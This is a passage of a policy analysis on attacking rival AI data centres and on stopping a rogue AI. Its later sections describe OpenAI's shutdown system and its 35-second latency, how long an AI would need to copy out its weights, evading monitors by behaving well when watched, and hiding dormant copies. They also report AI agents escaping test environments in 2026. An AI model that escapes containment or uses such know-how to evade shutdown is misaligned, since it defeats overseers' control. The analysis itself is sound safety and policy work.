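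Hendrycks and colleagues think no current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre. Brookings considers reinforced buildings, jamming and air defence costly and possibly unreliable against a sustained attack by cheap drones. These defences also do little for a data centre whose electricity comes from an undefended power station. American developers increasingly build generators beside their data centres, which frees them from the public grid but puts the power supply and the chips in the same target area.

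Burying the data centre would protect it from most conventional weapons. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary data centre, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. That sum is less daunting than when they wrote in early 2025. Amazon's budget for this year is of the same order, and some analysts expect the largest cloud companies together to spend more than a trillion dollars by 2027.

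Time is the bigger obstacle. If an ordinary site takes 18 months to build, a buried one would take four and a half to seven and a half years. A government that started digging when it saw the first signs of an intelligence explosion would almost certainly finish too late. The government would also have to guess the project's size years in advance, because enlarging a bunker to hold ten times as many chips would be extremely difficult.

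A bunker would still have weak points. A data centre that uses a gigawatt of electricity gives off a gigawatt of heat, and its cooling equipment has to connect with the surface somewhere. Hackers and disloyal employees could do as much harm below ground as above it. Rivals would also see the excavation and might attack before it was finished, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres.

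### Training spread over several sites

Spreading an AI project across many sites may be its best defence. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer whose data centre is destroyed can move training to another, and that new methods make AI projects less dependent on any one building. If ten equal sites share a training run and an attack destroys two of them, the other eight can continue at roughly four-fifths of the original pace.

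The difficulty is that the chips have to keep exchanging results. In ordinary training, they all adjust the model a little at each step and combine their adjustments before the next one. If the sites are far apart, each can train its own copy for many steps before they combine them. The connection between sites then has to carry roughly

$$\text{data per second} = \frac{\text{size of the model}}{k \times \text{seconds per step}}$$

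where $k$ is the number of steps between exchanges. Take a model of a trillion parameters that occupies 2 terabytes, with steps that last ten seconds. If the sites exchange the whole model after every step, each needs to send 200 gigabytes a second, which would require an expensive dedicated network. If they do so every 500 steps, 0.4 gigabytes a second is enough, and ordinary commercial fibre can carry that. The copies drift apart between exchanges, however, so the developer may need more computing to get an equally good model.

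Spreading a project across many sites does not necessarily hide it. Satellites can reliably detect sites that use about 10 megawatts or more, so a developer would need over a hundred smaller buildings to hide one gigawatt of computing. Each would need its own power connection, security and staff, and someone might reveal the project. Ten sites of 100 megawatts would be much easier to run. A rival could find them all, but would have to attack ten places instead of one, probably in several regions and with a greater risk of killing bystanders.

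Automated research may not need to be as concentrated in one place as training does. Thousands of AI systems researching separate problems can run in different data centres, as chatbots do now. Brookings reports that running models and continuing research seem to take a growing share of computing, although it cites an analysis by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute that found the trend unclear. If an intelligence explosion depended mainly on automated research, destroying the largest training site would leave much of that research untouched.

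The largest training runs still depend on a fairly small number of very large sites, which makes AI development more vulnerable to attack than most industries of comparable importance. That could change within a few years, well before anyone could finish many deep bunkers. The supporter of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney saw this problem and suggested that states could agree to keep their chips centralised, so that each could still stop the other. A government that expected an attack would be reluctant to sign. China would be especially reluctant, because it has fewer advanced chips to lose and its opponent has more ways to attack them.

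## How much time an attack would buy

The time an attacker gains by bombing a data centre depends on how quickly the owner can rebuild its programme, a process called reconstitution. The owner still has its staff, their knowledge, its copies of the models and any chips that survived, and the chip factories carry on making more. If the rival recovers in three months, the attacker has risked a war for very little, but a three-year recovery gives the attacker more time than the whole window might otherwise last.

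### A model of strikes on AI chips

In July 2026 a researcher published a quantitative model of missile strikes on American and Chinese AI infrastructure. The model starts with a capability target and calculates how much compute a developer would need to train an AI that reaches it. The two targets come from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the *AI 2027* forecasters. One is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all AI research and development without people. The other is superintelligence, defined as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

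Compute here means "effective" compute, the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new algorithm reaches the same ability with half the computing, effective compute doubles without any added chips.

The model also uses a forecast of how many chips each country would have if nobody attacked. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world's AI compute would grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100 chips in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. China starts with about 14% of the total. Its share falls to 9% by the time of the strike, assuming the United States partly closes the routes by which China imports, smuggles or rents chips.

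Fewer chips also mean slower progress in software, because researchers need chips for their experiments and, increasingly, to run the AI systems that design those experiments.

Last comes the strike itself, which removes some of the chips. If $A$ is the efficiency of the software, $C$ the amount of compute and $E^*$ the effective compute the target requires, then

$$E(t) = A(t)\,C(t), \qquad \text{delay} = t_{\text{attacked}}(E^*) - t_{\text{undisturbed}}(E^*)$$

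The researcher varied how much compute the attacker destroys, whether it also hits the chip factories, whether the attacks continue, and whether the victim's government gathers the surviving chips into one project.

### What each strike achieves

Minimal strikes hit either the data centres or the chip supply. Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's existing compute has very little effect on when it reaches superintelligence, because the country adds more compute each year than the last and soon outgrows the loss. Destroying the chip factories instead gives a peak delay nearly ten times as long. But this works best early on, because by the time there is good evidence of very powerful AI, most of the chips a developer needs are already in its data centres.

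A medium strike hits both the chips a country already has and its supply of new ones. This hardly increases the longest possible delay, but governments could attack later and still gain useful time, because a country that has just lost most of its chips depends much more on new ones.

In the maximal scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of existing compute and then 90% of whatever the victim installs each month, indefinitely. Because the factories are damaged too, the victim gets few new chips and soon loses most of them. This scenario slows AI down the most, but it would mean a permanent bombing campaign against a nuclear power, with little chance of making peace.

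The researcher suggests treating an attack on compute as a delay of one to five years. No scenario gave a delay of more than three years if the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. The attacker would have to hit several dozen targets in the rival's country and in the supply chain, some of them with many separate buildings. A rival determined to continue would still reach superintelligence eventually.

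Software accounts for the three-year ceiling. In the growth equation for an intelligence explosion, the speed of research varies with $C^{\lambda}$, where $C$ is compute. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, cutting compute to a tenth slows research to $0.1^{0.5}$, or about 32% of its former speed. Work that would have taken one more year then takes a little over three, so the attacker gains about two years. If $\lambda$ is about 0.6, research slows to a quarter of its former speed and the attacker gains about three years. At 0.8, the gain is more than five years. This calculation leaves out replacement chips and the compute needed for a final training run, so it can't reproduce the model's results. It suggests, though, that the ceiling could move by years if research depends on compute slightly more or less than the model assumes.

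Nobody knows that dependence well. The forecasters whose software model the researcher borrowed say only some of its parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. In some of their simulations, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes months. In others, the intelligence explosion stalls until the developer gets more compute. An attack on chips would buy much more time in the second case, because the developer is short of chips.

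### A worked example

Much of the result depends on whether the factories keep delivering, which a simpler calculation shows. Suppose a country's compute doubles every nine months and an attack destroys 90% of it. If new chips still arrive exactly as planned, compute $t$ months later, as a multiple of the level before the attack, is

$$C(t) = 2^{t/9} - 0.9$$

This returns to 1, the old level, after about 8.3 months. A milestone that needs four times the old level would come after 20.6 months instead of 18, a delay of less than three months. This delay is shorter because the number of missing chips stays the same while the total grows, so they become a small part of it.

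If growth instead has to restart from the surviving tenth, then

$$C(t) = 0.1 \times 2^{t/9}$$

and the country needs about 30 months to recover. Every later milestone slips by the same 30 months. The table adds two more cases, in which the factories stop for two years and then carry on from where they left off.

| Compute needed for the milestone (level before the attack = 1) | 90% of chips destroyed, factories on schedule | Factories stop for two years, no chips destroyed | Both | Growth restarts from the surviving tenth |
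|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | no delay | 32 months | 30 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 24 months | 29 months | 30 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 24 months | 27 months | 30 months |
| 10 | 1 month | 24 months | 25 months | 30 months |

The top row describes a government that attacks late, when its rival already has enough chips for superintelligence and lacks only the software. Stopping the factories alone achieves nothing at that point. For milestones further off, the factories matter far more than the data centres.

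The nine-month doubling time is only illustrative, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the same figure for new computing capacity. The total capacity in use can grow at a different rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, a doubling time of seven and a half months. A later figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, growth of 2.6 times in a year, implies a doubling time of a little under nine months.

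These rates are all faster than the strike model's baseline growth of 2.25 times a year, so a victim might replace its chips somewhat sooner than the model implies. The baseline has otherwise been fairly accurate. Dean expected the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million had been sold by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running.

Growth may not stay this fast. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that compute will grow only 1.25 times a year by 2031, mainly because the machines that print advanced chips are in short supply. At that rate, compute doubles in about 37 months. A country that lost 90% of its chips would need nearly three years to regain its old level even with every factory on schedule, roughly four times as long as the 8 months in the table. An attack might therefore buy more time in a few years than it would now,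 unless software had made the lost chips unnecessary.

### Whether the building would continue

The strike model assumes that the victim keeps racing despite the attack and spends whatever it takes to keep to its original plans. Its author admits that private investors might not. Few would want to pay for another multibillion-dollar data centre just after missiles had destroyed the last one, and insurers would be no more willing to cover it.

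A government could pay instead, but it would need hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, about two-thirds of it for servers and networks. At that rate, replacing all 96 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks worldwide, which total 15.1 gigawatts, would cost about $570 billion. Keeping up the planned growth would cost still more, since the industry's yearly investment in AI was heading for $1 trillion in 2026, about what the United States spends on its armed forces each year. A country that thought it was losing a race for survival might well spend that much, as countries at war have spent far larger shares of their income.

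The victim could not shorten construction by much by spending more. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. If the attacker left half-finished sites alone, the victim could finish them and install the chips due in the next year or two. If it hit those sites as well, new chips might pile up in warehouses while the victim looked for buildings with enough power and cooling. The 8-month recovery in the table is therefore close to a best case for the victim. The 30-month recovery seems too long as long as the chip factories are abroad and undamaged, because their output does not depend on how many chips the victim still has.

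### How many data centres an attacker would have to find

Destroying 90% of a large country's compute is far more ambitious than it sounds. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. If the world total has grown 2.6-fold since the end of 2025, it is now equivalent to around 50 million H100s, and Colossus 2 is about 3% of it. Worldwide growth would replace Colossus 2's capacity in less than two weeks.

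Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. By the central estimate, destroying every site in it would leave more than half the world's AI compute working. If total compute had been doubling every nine months and factories kept delivering chips on schedule, it would return to its pre-attack level in about five months. A milestone needing four times that level would be delayed by about six weeks. Many of the uncounted chips are probably in data centres of less than 100 megawatts, which are harder to find and barely worth striking individually.

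"Several dozen targets" looks like a low estimate for a strike on 90% of American compute, although intelligence agencies have better information than Epoch AI, which relies mostly on satellite images, permits and company statements, and the attacker might care about only one country or one company. That estimate is more believable for China, which has far fewer chips. Huawei's large site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

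### Taiwan and the chip factories

The supply of AI chips is much more concentrated than their use. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of them, by Dean's estimate. It also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. South Korea's SK Hynix has about 60% of the market for that memory. According to the strike model, the world has no more than about ten factories for advanced chips and packaging, and losing them would probably remove more than 90% of future compute for years.

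Some kinds of damage would matter less than this suggests. In 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines, and Dean expected them to need no more than about 40% by 2027. Most of the rest went into phones and computers. If TSMC lost half the capacity of those lines, it could in principle use all that remained for AI chips and delay the phone chips. Packaging and memory have no such reserve, because AI already uses most of the advanced packaging and Dean expected both to limit chip production.

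A war over Taiwan could slow AI development even if AI played no part in the decision to fight. China might also blockade the island to slow the United States down without attacking American soil. The United States depends heavily on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, although the company has begun making advanced chips in Arizona. China would suffer as well, since many of its developers rely on Nvidia chips, legal or smuggled, that TSMC makes. China's own leading chipmaker, SMIC, is years behind TSMC.

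The United States has little reason to want TSMC's factories destroyed. It would gain more from attacking the Chinese chipmaker SMIC while continuing to buy from Taiwan, so attacks on the chip supply would not threaten both sides equally. Attacking TSMC's factories is China's most damaging option, but it would also hurt China's own AI industry and probably start a war over an island that China wants for other reasons.

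A blockade would also take time to have any effect, because American companies would keep the chips they already had and could go on improving their software. As the table shows, a blockade that stopped the factories for two years would delay a milestone that needs twice today's compute by two years, but would not delay one that needs no more chips.

### Giving the surviving chips to one laboratory

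After an attack, the government could seize the country's remaining AI chips and give them to its leading AI company. In the strike model, that company gets 90% of all surviving and new compute and uses it only for research, which nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike.

The leading laboratories use only a modest part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half. Much of the rest goes to recommending videos, generating images or running less advanced models.

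Suppose the leading company uses 15% of its country's compute and, as in the strike model, spends 37% of that on serving customers. Its research gets the rest, which is $0.15 \times 0.63$, or about 9.5% of national compute. If an attack destroys 90% of the country's compute and these shares stay the same, the company's research is left with less than 1% of the original total. But if the government gives the company 90% of what survives, all for research, it has 9% of the original total, almost as much as its research had before the attack.

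The same calculation gives a bad result for an attacker that blockades Taiwan. The United States would lose none of the chips it already has, so if the blockade frightened Washington into taking over 90% of national compute, described in the strike model as "involuntary industrial policy", the leading laboratory would have more than nine times its previous research compute.

In practice, chips would be harder to pool. Google, Amazon and Nvidia design different ones, and engineers would need time to adapt their software to all of them. The surviving chips would also tend to be in small, scattered sites, since the attacker would have aimed at the largest. The leading laboratory probably relied on those large sites more than most companies did. But a government could quickly order companies to share their chips. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch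 AI's count, and the US Defense Production Act already lets the president make firms put defence orders first.

This reserve is shrinking as the leading companies take a larger share. In Epoch AI's illustration, if two companies together had 20% of the world's compute and grew a third faster than everyone else, they would have about 80% within five years. If the leading company already used 40% of its country's compute, its research would have had about 25% before the attack, and a drop to 9% would be a serious loss. The model's most discouraging result for attackers may therefore hold for only a few years.

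### Whose delay it is

An attacker also has to consider retaliation against its own AI programme. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and a Chinese attack sets it back by two years. China would then lead by eighteen months, but only until the United States set China back by the same amount. The United States would then be six months ahead again, and both programmes would have been delayed by two years. The strike model's author thinks China would probably fare worse than this, and considers a Chinese first strike almost infeasible anyway because the targets are so numerous and distant.

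A government that wanted to win the race would have gained nothing from such an exchange. One that feared any superintelligence, including its own, might consider it a success if both sides lost two years. It would then need to use that time for research on keeping AI under control or to reach an agreement to stop. The paper that presents the strike model expresses doubt that either would go well. The victim would move its project into protected sites under military control and concentrate on AI that could defeat the attacker, and it would have less reason to treat the attacker gently if it won.

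### Osirak, al-Kibar and Natanz

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes often enough to show how the targeted countries respond. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. France, which had built the reactor, did not replace it, so the raid succeeded in depriving Iraq of the hardware.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found a more mixed result in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). Iraq had no dedicated nuclear weapons programme at the time, and the attack led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. Without the reactor, Iraqi scientists had to enrich uranium instead, which was slower and more difficult. Their programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer concluded that a preventive attack can make the technical work harder and still increase the danger in the long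 run.

Iraq's nuclear programme ended only after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors dismantled it. Bombing had missed much of it. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, the target list included two nuclear sites when the air campaign began, and inspectors later found more than twenty.

Syria seems to have given up on building a reactor after Israel bombed one at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, in September 2007. American officials said North Korea had helped to build it. Syria denied that it was a reactor, cleared away the ruins and is not known to have tried again. Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Syria not to respond. Civil war broke out less than four years after the attack, so it is unclear whether Syria would have tried again in peacetime.

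The Stuxnet cyberattack caused a shorter delay. Iran replaced roughly a thousand centrifuges at its Natanz plant, and its total output of enriched uranium kept rising.

Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared historical attacks on nuclear programmes in *Attacking the Atom* (2011) and found that bombing could delay a programme, but that the results varied widely. Osirak and al-Kibar were each a single building that the owner could not have built without foreign help. Natanz used thousands of machines that Iran could make for itself. AI chips are more like those machines than like the Osirak reactor in this respect, at least for a country with access to the factories that make them.

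### Iran since June 2025

The attacks on Iran in June 2025 were far larger. Israel bombed nuclear sites for days and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, and the United States then hit Natanz, Isfahan and the underground plant at Fordow. American officials disagreed about how much the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program. A leaked early assessment from the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. The director of the CIA said rebuilding would take years, and the Pentagon later settled on one to two years.

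These officials had satellites, spies and intercepted conversations, and the targets were among the most closely watched buildings in the world, yet their estimates still differed severalfold. A government that bombed a rival's data centres would probably know even less about how much time it had gained, because it would have to guess how many chips had survived and what the rival's researchers were doing with them.

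Some of the uncertainty was about uranium that Iran might have moved. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium was. The attacks had damaged the machines that enriched the uranium, but had also made the uranium harder to find. About eight months later the United States attacked Iran again, and that operation led to the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres.

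Model weights are an AI project's equivalent of the enriched uranium, but they are far easier to hide than 440 kilograms of uranium because the owner can keep any number of copies.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The compute needed for a given level of AI keeps falling as software improves. A developer that has lost nine-tenths of its chips can therefore hope to make up the loss by finding algorithms ten times as efficient, and it may have thousands of AI researchers looking for them. Iraq had no comparable option in 1985, because a nuclear bomb needs a certain amount of fissile material and engineering can reduce that amount only so far.

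Iraq also took a decade to get close to a bomb by its second route, which gave other governments time to notice and respond. An AI company could restart its work in other data centres within days, as Yandex did with its ordinary services. But a one-year delay, which meant little in a twenty-year nuclear programme, could matter a great deal if the whole window for stopping a superintelligence lasts only a year or two.

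Data centres earn money, unlike reactors built for weapons, so the victim of a strike would have commercial as well as military reasons to rebuild. It could also draw on a worldwide industry that was already making replacements, whereas a nuclear programme under sanctions has to buy its parts from smugglers or make them itself.

In Iraq's case, the attack turned a vague interest into a secret state project. In the United States, competing private companies still do most AI development and sell their models to the public. A foreign attack could well end that by persuading the government to combine the best researchers and the remaining chips in one project. The United States might then start again with less equipment but much more determination to reach superintelligence first.

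The nuclear precedents are least useful for predicting how the victim would respond to the attacker. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were bombed, and Syria did not respond at all. Rendall and colleagues doubt that eliminating a rival's AI programme is feasible, and point out that the two countries furthest ahead, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

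## Stopping an AI system that acts against its makers

Stopping a rogue AI could be far easier than stopping another country's project, as long as somebody acts before it has copies elsewhere.

In 2026, AI agents left their test environments at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI paused part of its most advanced training after one of the incidents, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

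### While it runs only in its makers' data centres

The company that runs the AI can stop it fastest because it can switch off its own computers without a court order. A model acts only while chips are computing its next words or commands, a process called inference. If the chips stop running inference, the model stops completely, although its weights stay in storage.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a system of the same name built for this purpose. OpenAI says it tracks all inference in the company's research, including the work of agents in training and testing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how it works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's ID to Control Room. When the job next requests inference, the software checks the job's permission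 and refuses the request. The software stores recent permissions briefly to save work, so a complete stop can take up to 35 seconds after the order.

If Control Room fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. Without this safeguard, a capable AI might start by disabling the off switch.

OpenAI's earlier arrangements were much slower. At the start of September, alerts went to researchers and security engineers, who paused the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). In an incident later that month, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody ended the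 run by hand until two and a half hours later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

How much such a delay matters depends partly on how long an AI would need to send its own weights to another computer. For a model that occupies 2 terabytes, the time is simply its size divided by the speed of the connection:

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy the whole model |
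|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | under 3 minutes |

Even on the fastest of these connections, an AI could copy out less than a quarter of the model in 35 seconds. A connection of 2 gigabits a second would be enough to copy out the whole model in two and a half hours. A developer can therefore gain a lot of time by limiting how fast data can leave the building. It would also have to cut the connection during an emergency, because an ordinary copying program that the AI had already started might keep running after the AI had stopped.

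OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and automatically stops a training job if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes alignment tests and close monitoring once staff begin to use a model.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring model decides to intervene. If an AI behaves well whenever it suspects that someone is watching, there may be no alert. Control Room removes most of $T_{\text{act}}$ but shortens $T_{\text{notice}}$ much less.

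### Who could order the company to stop

A company might refuse to stop its best model, or argue for days about whether the danger was real. No federal law clearly lets a US official order a company to shut down an AI model, though the Justice Department could ask a judge for an emergency injunction. The president can close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, but it is doubtful that this power covers a data centre doing research. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required large developers to be able to shut their models down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

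Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order developers to slow, suspend or shut down a system after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reported that the grounds for an order would include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

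The House has not passed the bill. Lieu, who has just become chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the new members take office in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The bipartisan kill switch bill seems better suited to a chatbot that causes a disaster than to an emerging superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that officials could intervene when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, but a company's most dangerous model might be one that it uses only for its own research. The penalties are also fairly small for a company that thinks it is about to dominate the world economy. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), defying a shutdown order would cost up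 to $20 million a day, or about $600 million a month, which is small compared with the cost of the data centres.

The European Commission can order the recall of a general-purpose model, but only from the EU market, so a recall would not shut down a copy running in Texas. It is also unsettled whether the EU's duty to report serious incidents covers the OpenAI model behind the July intrusion, which OpenAI says it never put on the market.

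Britain has broader emergency powers, though nobody has tested them on AI. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security, and these can let officials seize or destroy property. Ministers could probably use the act to close a data centre in Britain, but it gives them no authority over one in the United States.

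Someone also has to physically carry out the order. Cutting the public electricity supply may not be enough, because data centres have backup batteries and generators. If the staff do not cooperate, officers have to enter the building with someone who knows which equipment to switch off. A government that had agreed the procedure with the company in advance might manage this within an hour or two. Without that preparation, finding the right site and settling who has authority could take days.

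### When copies run on outside machines

A maker's off switch does not work on a copy of its AI running on a rented or hacked computer, but a large model needs powerful chips with a lot of memory. A 2-terabyte model would fill the memory of 25 H100 chips. If the AI compressed itself to a quarter of that size, it would still need about seven, roughly the number in one expensive server. It could use ordinary office computers to send messages, store encrypted pieces of itself or attack other networks, but it would run the model itself on more powerful machines.

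Those machines mostly belong to cloud companies and other large firms, which have records of who pays for what. In RepliBench, a set of tests that Britain's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, models could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. Models have improved a lot since then and may no longer have these difficulties, but cloud companies could still use identity checks to catch an AI pretending to be a customer.

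Governments have some experience removing malicious software from other people's computers. In 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to remove hackers' software from hundreds of American email servers without asking the owners first. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had removed a Chinese spying program from about 4,200 computers in the United States. These operations worked because the software was simple and did not act to avoid removal. They also needed a judge's approval and applied only to machines in one country.

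In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University divides the response to a rogue AI into containment, which stops it from spreading and acting, and neutralisation, which then removes it. If officials reconnect the networks before they have removed the AI, it can spread and act again. An AI might leave inactive copies on many devices and restart them when the emergency measures end.

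Even a very successful sweep may therefore gain only a few weeks. If copies double in number every $D$ weeks and a sweep removes a share $r$ of them, the survivors regain their old number after

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{1}{1-r}$$

If the copies double every two weeks, their number would recover from a 90% cut in less than seven weeks and from a 99% cut in about thirteen. If officials repeated the sweep every two weeks, they would have to remove more than half of the copies each time for the number to fall. Later sweeps would be harder, since the surviving copies would be the best hidden and might have information about how investigators found the others.

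The shortage of good chips would slow the AI's growth, and cloud companies could slow it further by checking every large customer at once. Governments would have the best chance of stopping the AI if they quietly found most of its copies and then shut them down on the same day in every country involved. That would require foreign governments to trust the evidence and keep the plan secret from an AI that might be reading their email.

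### Working out who is attacking

Officials might not know that they were dealing with an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports the results of an exercise on this problem, which RAND ran four times in 2025 with current and former officials, its own analysts and outside researchers. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. They learned that a huge cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones and parts of the water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. American intelligence agencies could not say who was responsible.

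The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. But they wanted China's immediate help if a rogue AI was responsible, so that networks could be locked down before the AI spread. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its close cooperation.

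In the second half of the exercise, a week later, the players learned that AI agents that no one controlled had carried out the attack. By then the agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking over factories. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively at that point.

The organisers wrote the scenario, so it isn't evidence that an AI would spread so far in a week, but it does show that experienced officials could lose that week because they couldn't identify who was responsible. A real AI could add to the confusion by leaving false evidence. It would have much to gain from a crisis between the United States and China, since those two governments together control most of the machines it could run on.

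The players thought some measures made sense whoever was responsible. Smith and colleagues list strengthening the protection of essential infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But the players thought the US government was poorly equipped to shut down such machines. Private companies own most of them, some come from abroad, and nobody had a list of which to shut down first.

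### Once it has spread worldwide

RAND's Michael Vermeer looked for last resorts that the United States could use alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and AI built to fight other AI. He left out more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, although he thinks they would often be better when officials know what to target.

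A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can create damaging voltages in wires and electronics on the ground. In principle this could destroy computers even if nobody knew exactly where they were. But the strongest pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take the United States about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

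Nobody can be sure what those explosions would do to an AI. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a building with metal walls and no windows can reduce it tenfold. Data centres may therefore survive better than the power lines that supply them. People would lose electricity and communications over huge areas, which could leave them less able to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like an American first strike and might retaliate before anyone could explain. Vermeer doubts that this option is viable, and that doubt seems justified.

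An internet shutdown would aim to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. The internet has no central switch, so Vermeer considers other ways to disrupt it. The large network operators could stop telling one another how to route traffic, but most of them are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act together. Governments could also take over the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. This looks easier to arrange, because only twelve organisations run these servers. Nine are American, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, which most people could not.

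Disconnecting the cables would be more thorough. Closing the 10 or 20 largest internet exchange points, along with key undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic, because a few big exchanges carry so much of it. Some traffic would still get through, since there are more than 1,000 active exchanges, over 600 undersea cables built or planned, and many private links and satellites. Hospitals, payment systems and power companies would lose connections they rely on, and governments would have to organise the hunt for the AI without the internet.

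None of these shutdowns would remove any copies of the rogue AI. Vermeer's remaining option, releasing specialised AI onto the same networks, might do so. He describes "digital vermin" that would spread between computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI that would find copies and delete them. The hunters could have a considerable advantage, since they could run on whole data centres while the rogue AI had only stolen machines. Vermeer thinks such tools are more promising than the other two options.

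The hunters are also entirely speculative. To beat an AI that adapts freely, they might need so much independence that people could lose control of them too. If engineers restrict them heavily, they may be too slow or predictable to win. Vermeer suggests using them before an internet shutdown. The order matters because a shutdown would cut the hunters off from many of the machines they were meant to clean.

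This makes worldwide coordination look more useful than dramatic action by one country. Officials in each country could close data centres, disconnect networks from each other and, in the worst case, turn off regional power supplies. Unlike a nuclear pulse, these measures leave the equipment intact, but they could still kill people. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare food supplies, medicines and backup power, partly so that leaders will be less afraid to order a necessary shutdown.

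### What a rogue AI would still need

An AI that had escaped every shutdown would still depend on physical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity, and thinks an AI would need all of them to function globally, though some might be enough for it to survive in one region.

Electricity is the most urgent of these needs. A data centre uses it constantly, and its backup generators need fuel deliveries. Power stations and transmission lines depend on many workers, so an AI that killed or drove away most people would soon lose power unless it had robots to do the workers' jobs.

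Repairs are less urgent. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days. At that rate, even if every fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% would have failed in a year, and half would still have been working after seven years. Pumps, transformers and network equipment also fail, so a neglected data centre would probably stop much sooner. But a lack of spare chips would not stop a rogue AI within the few months that matter most to a government trying to contain it.

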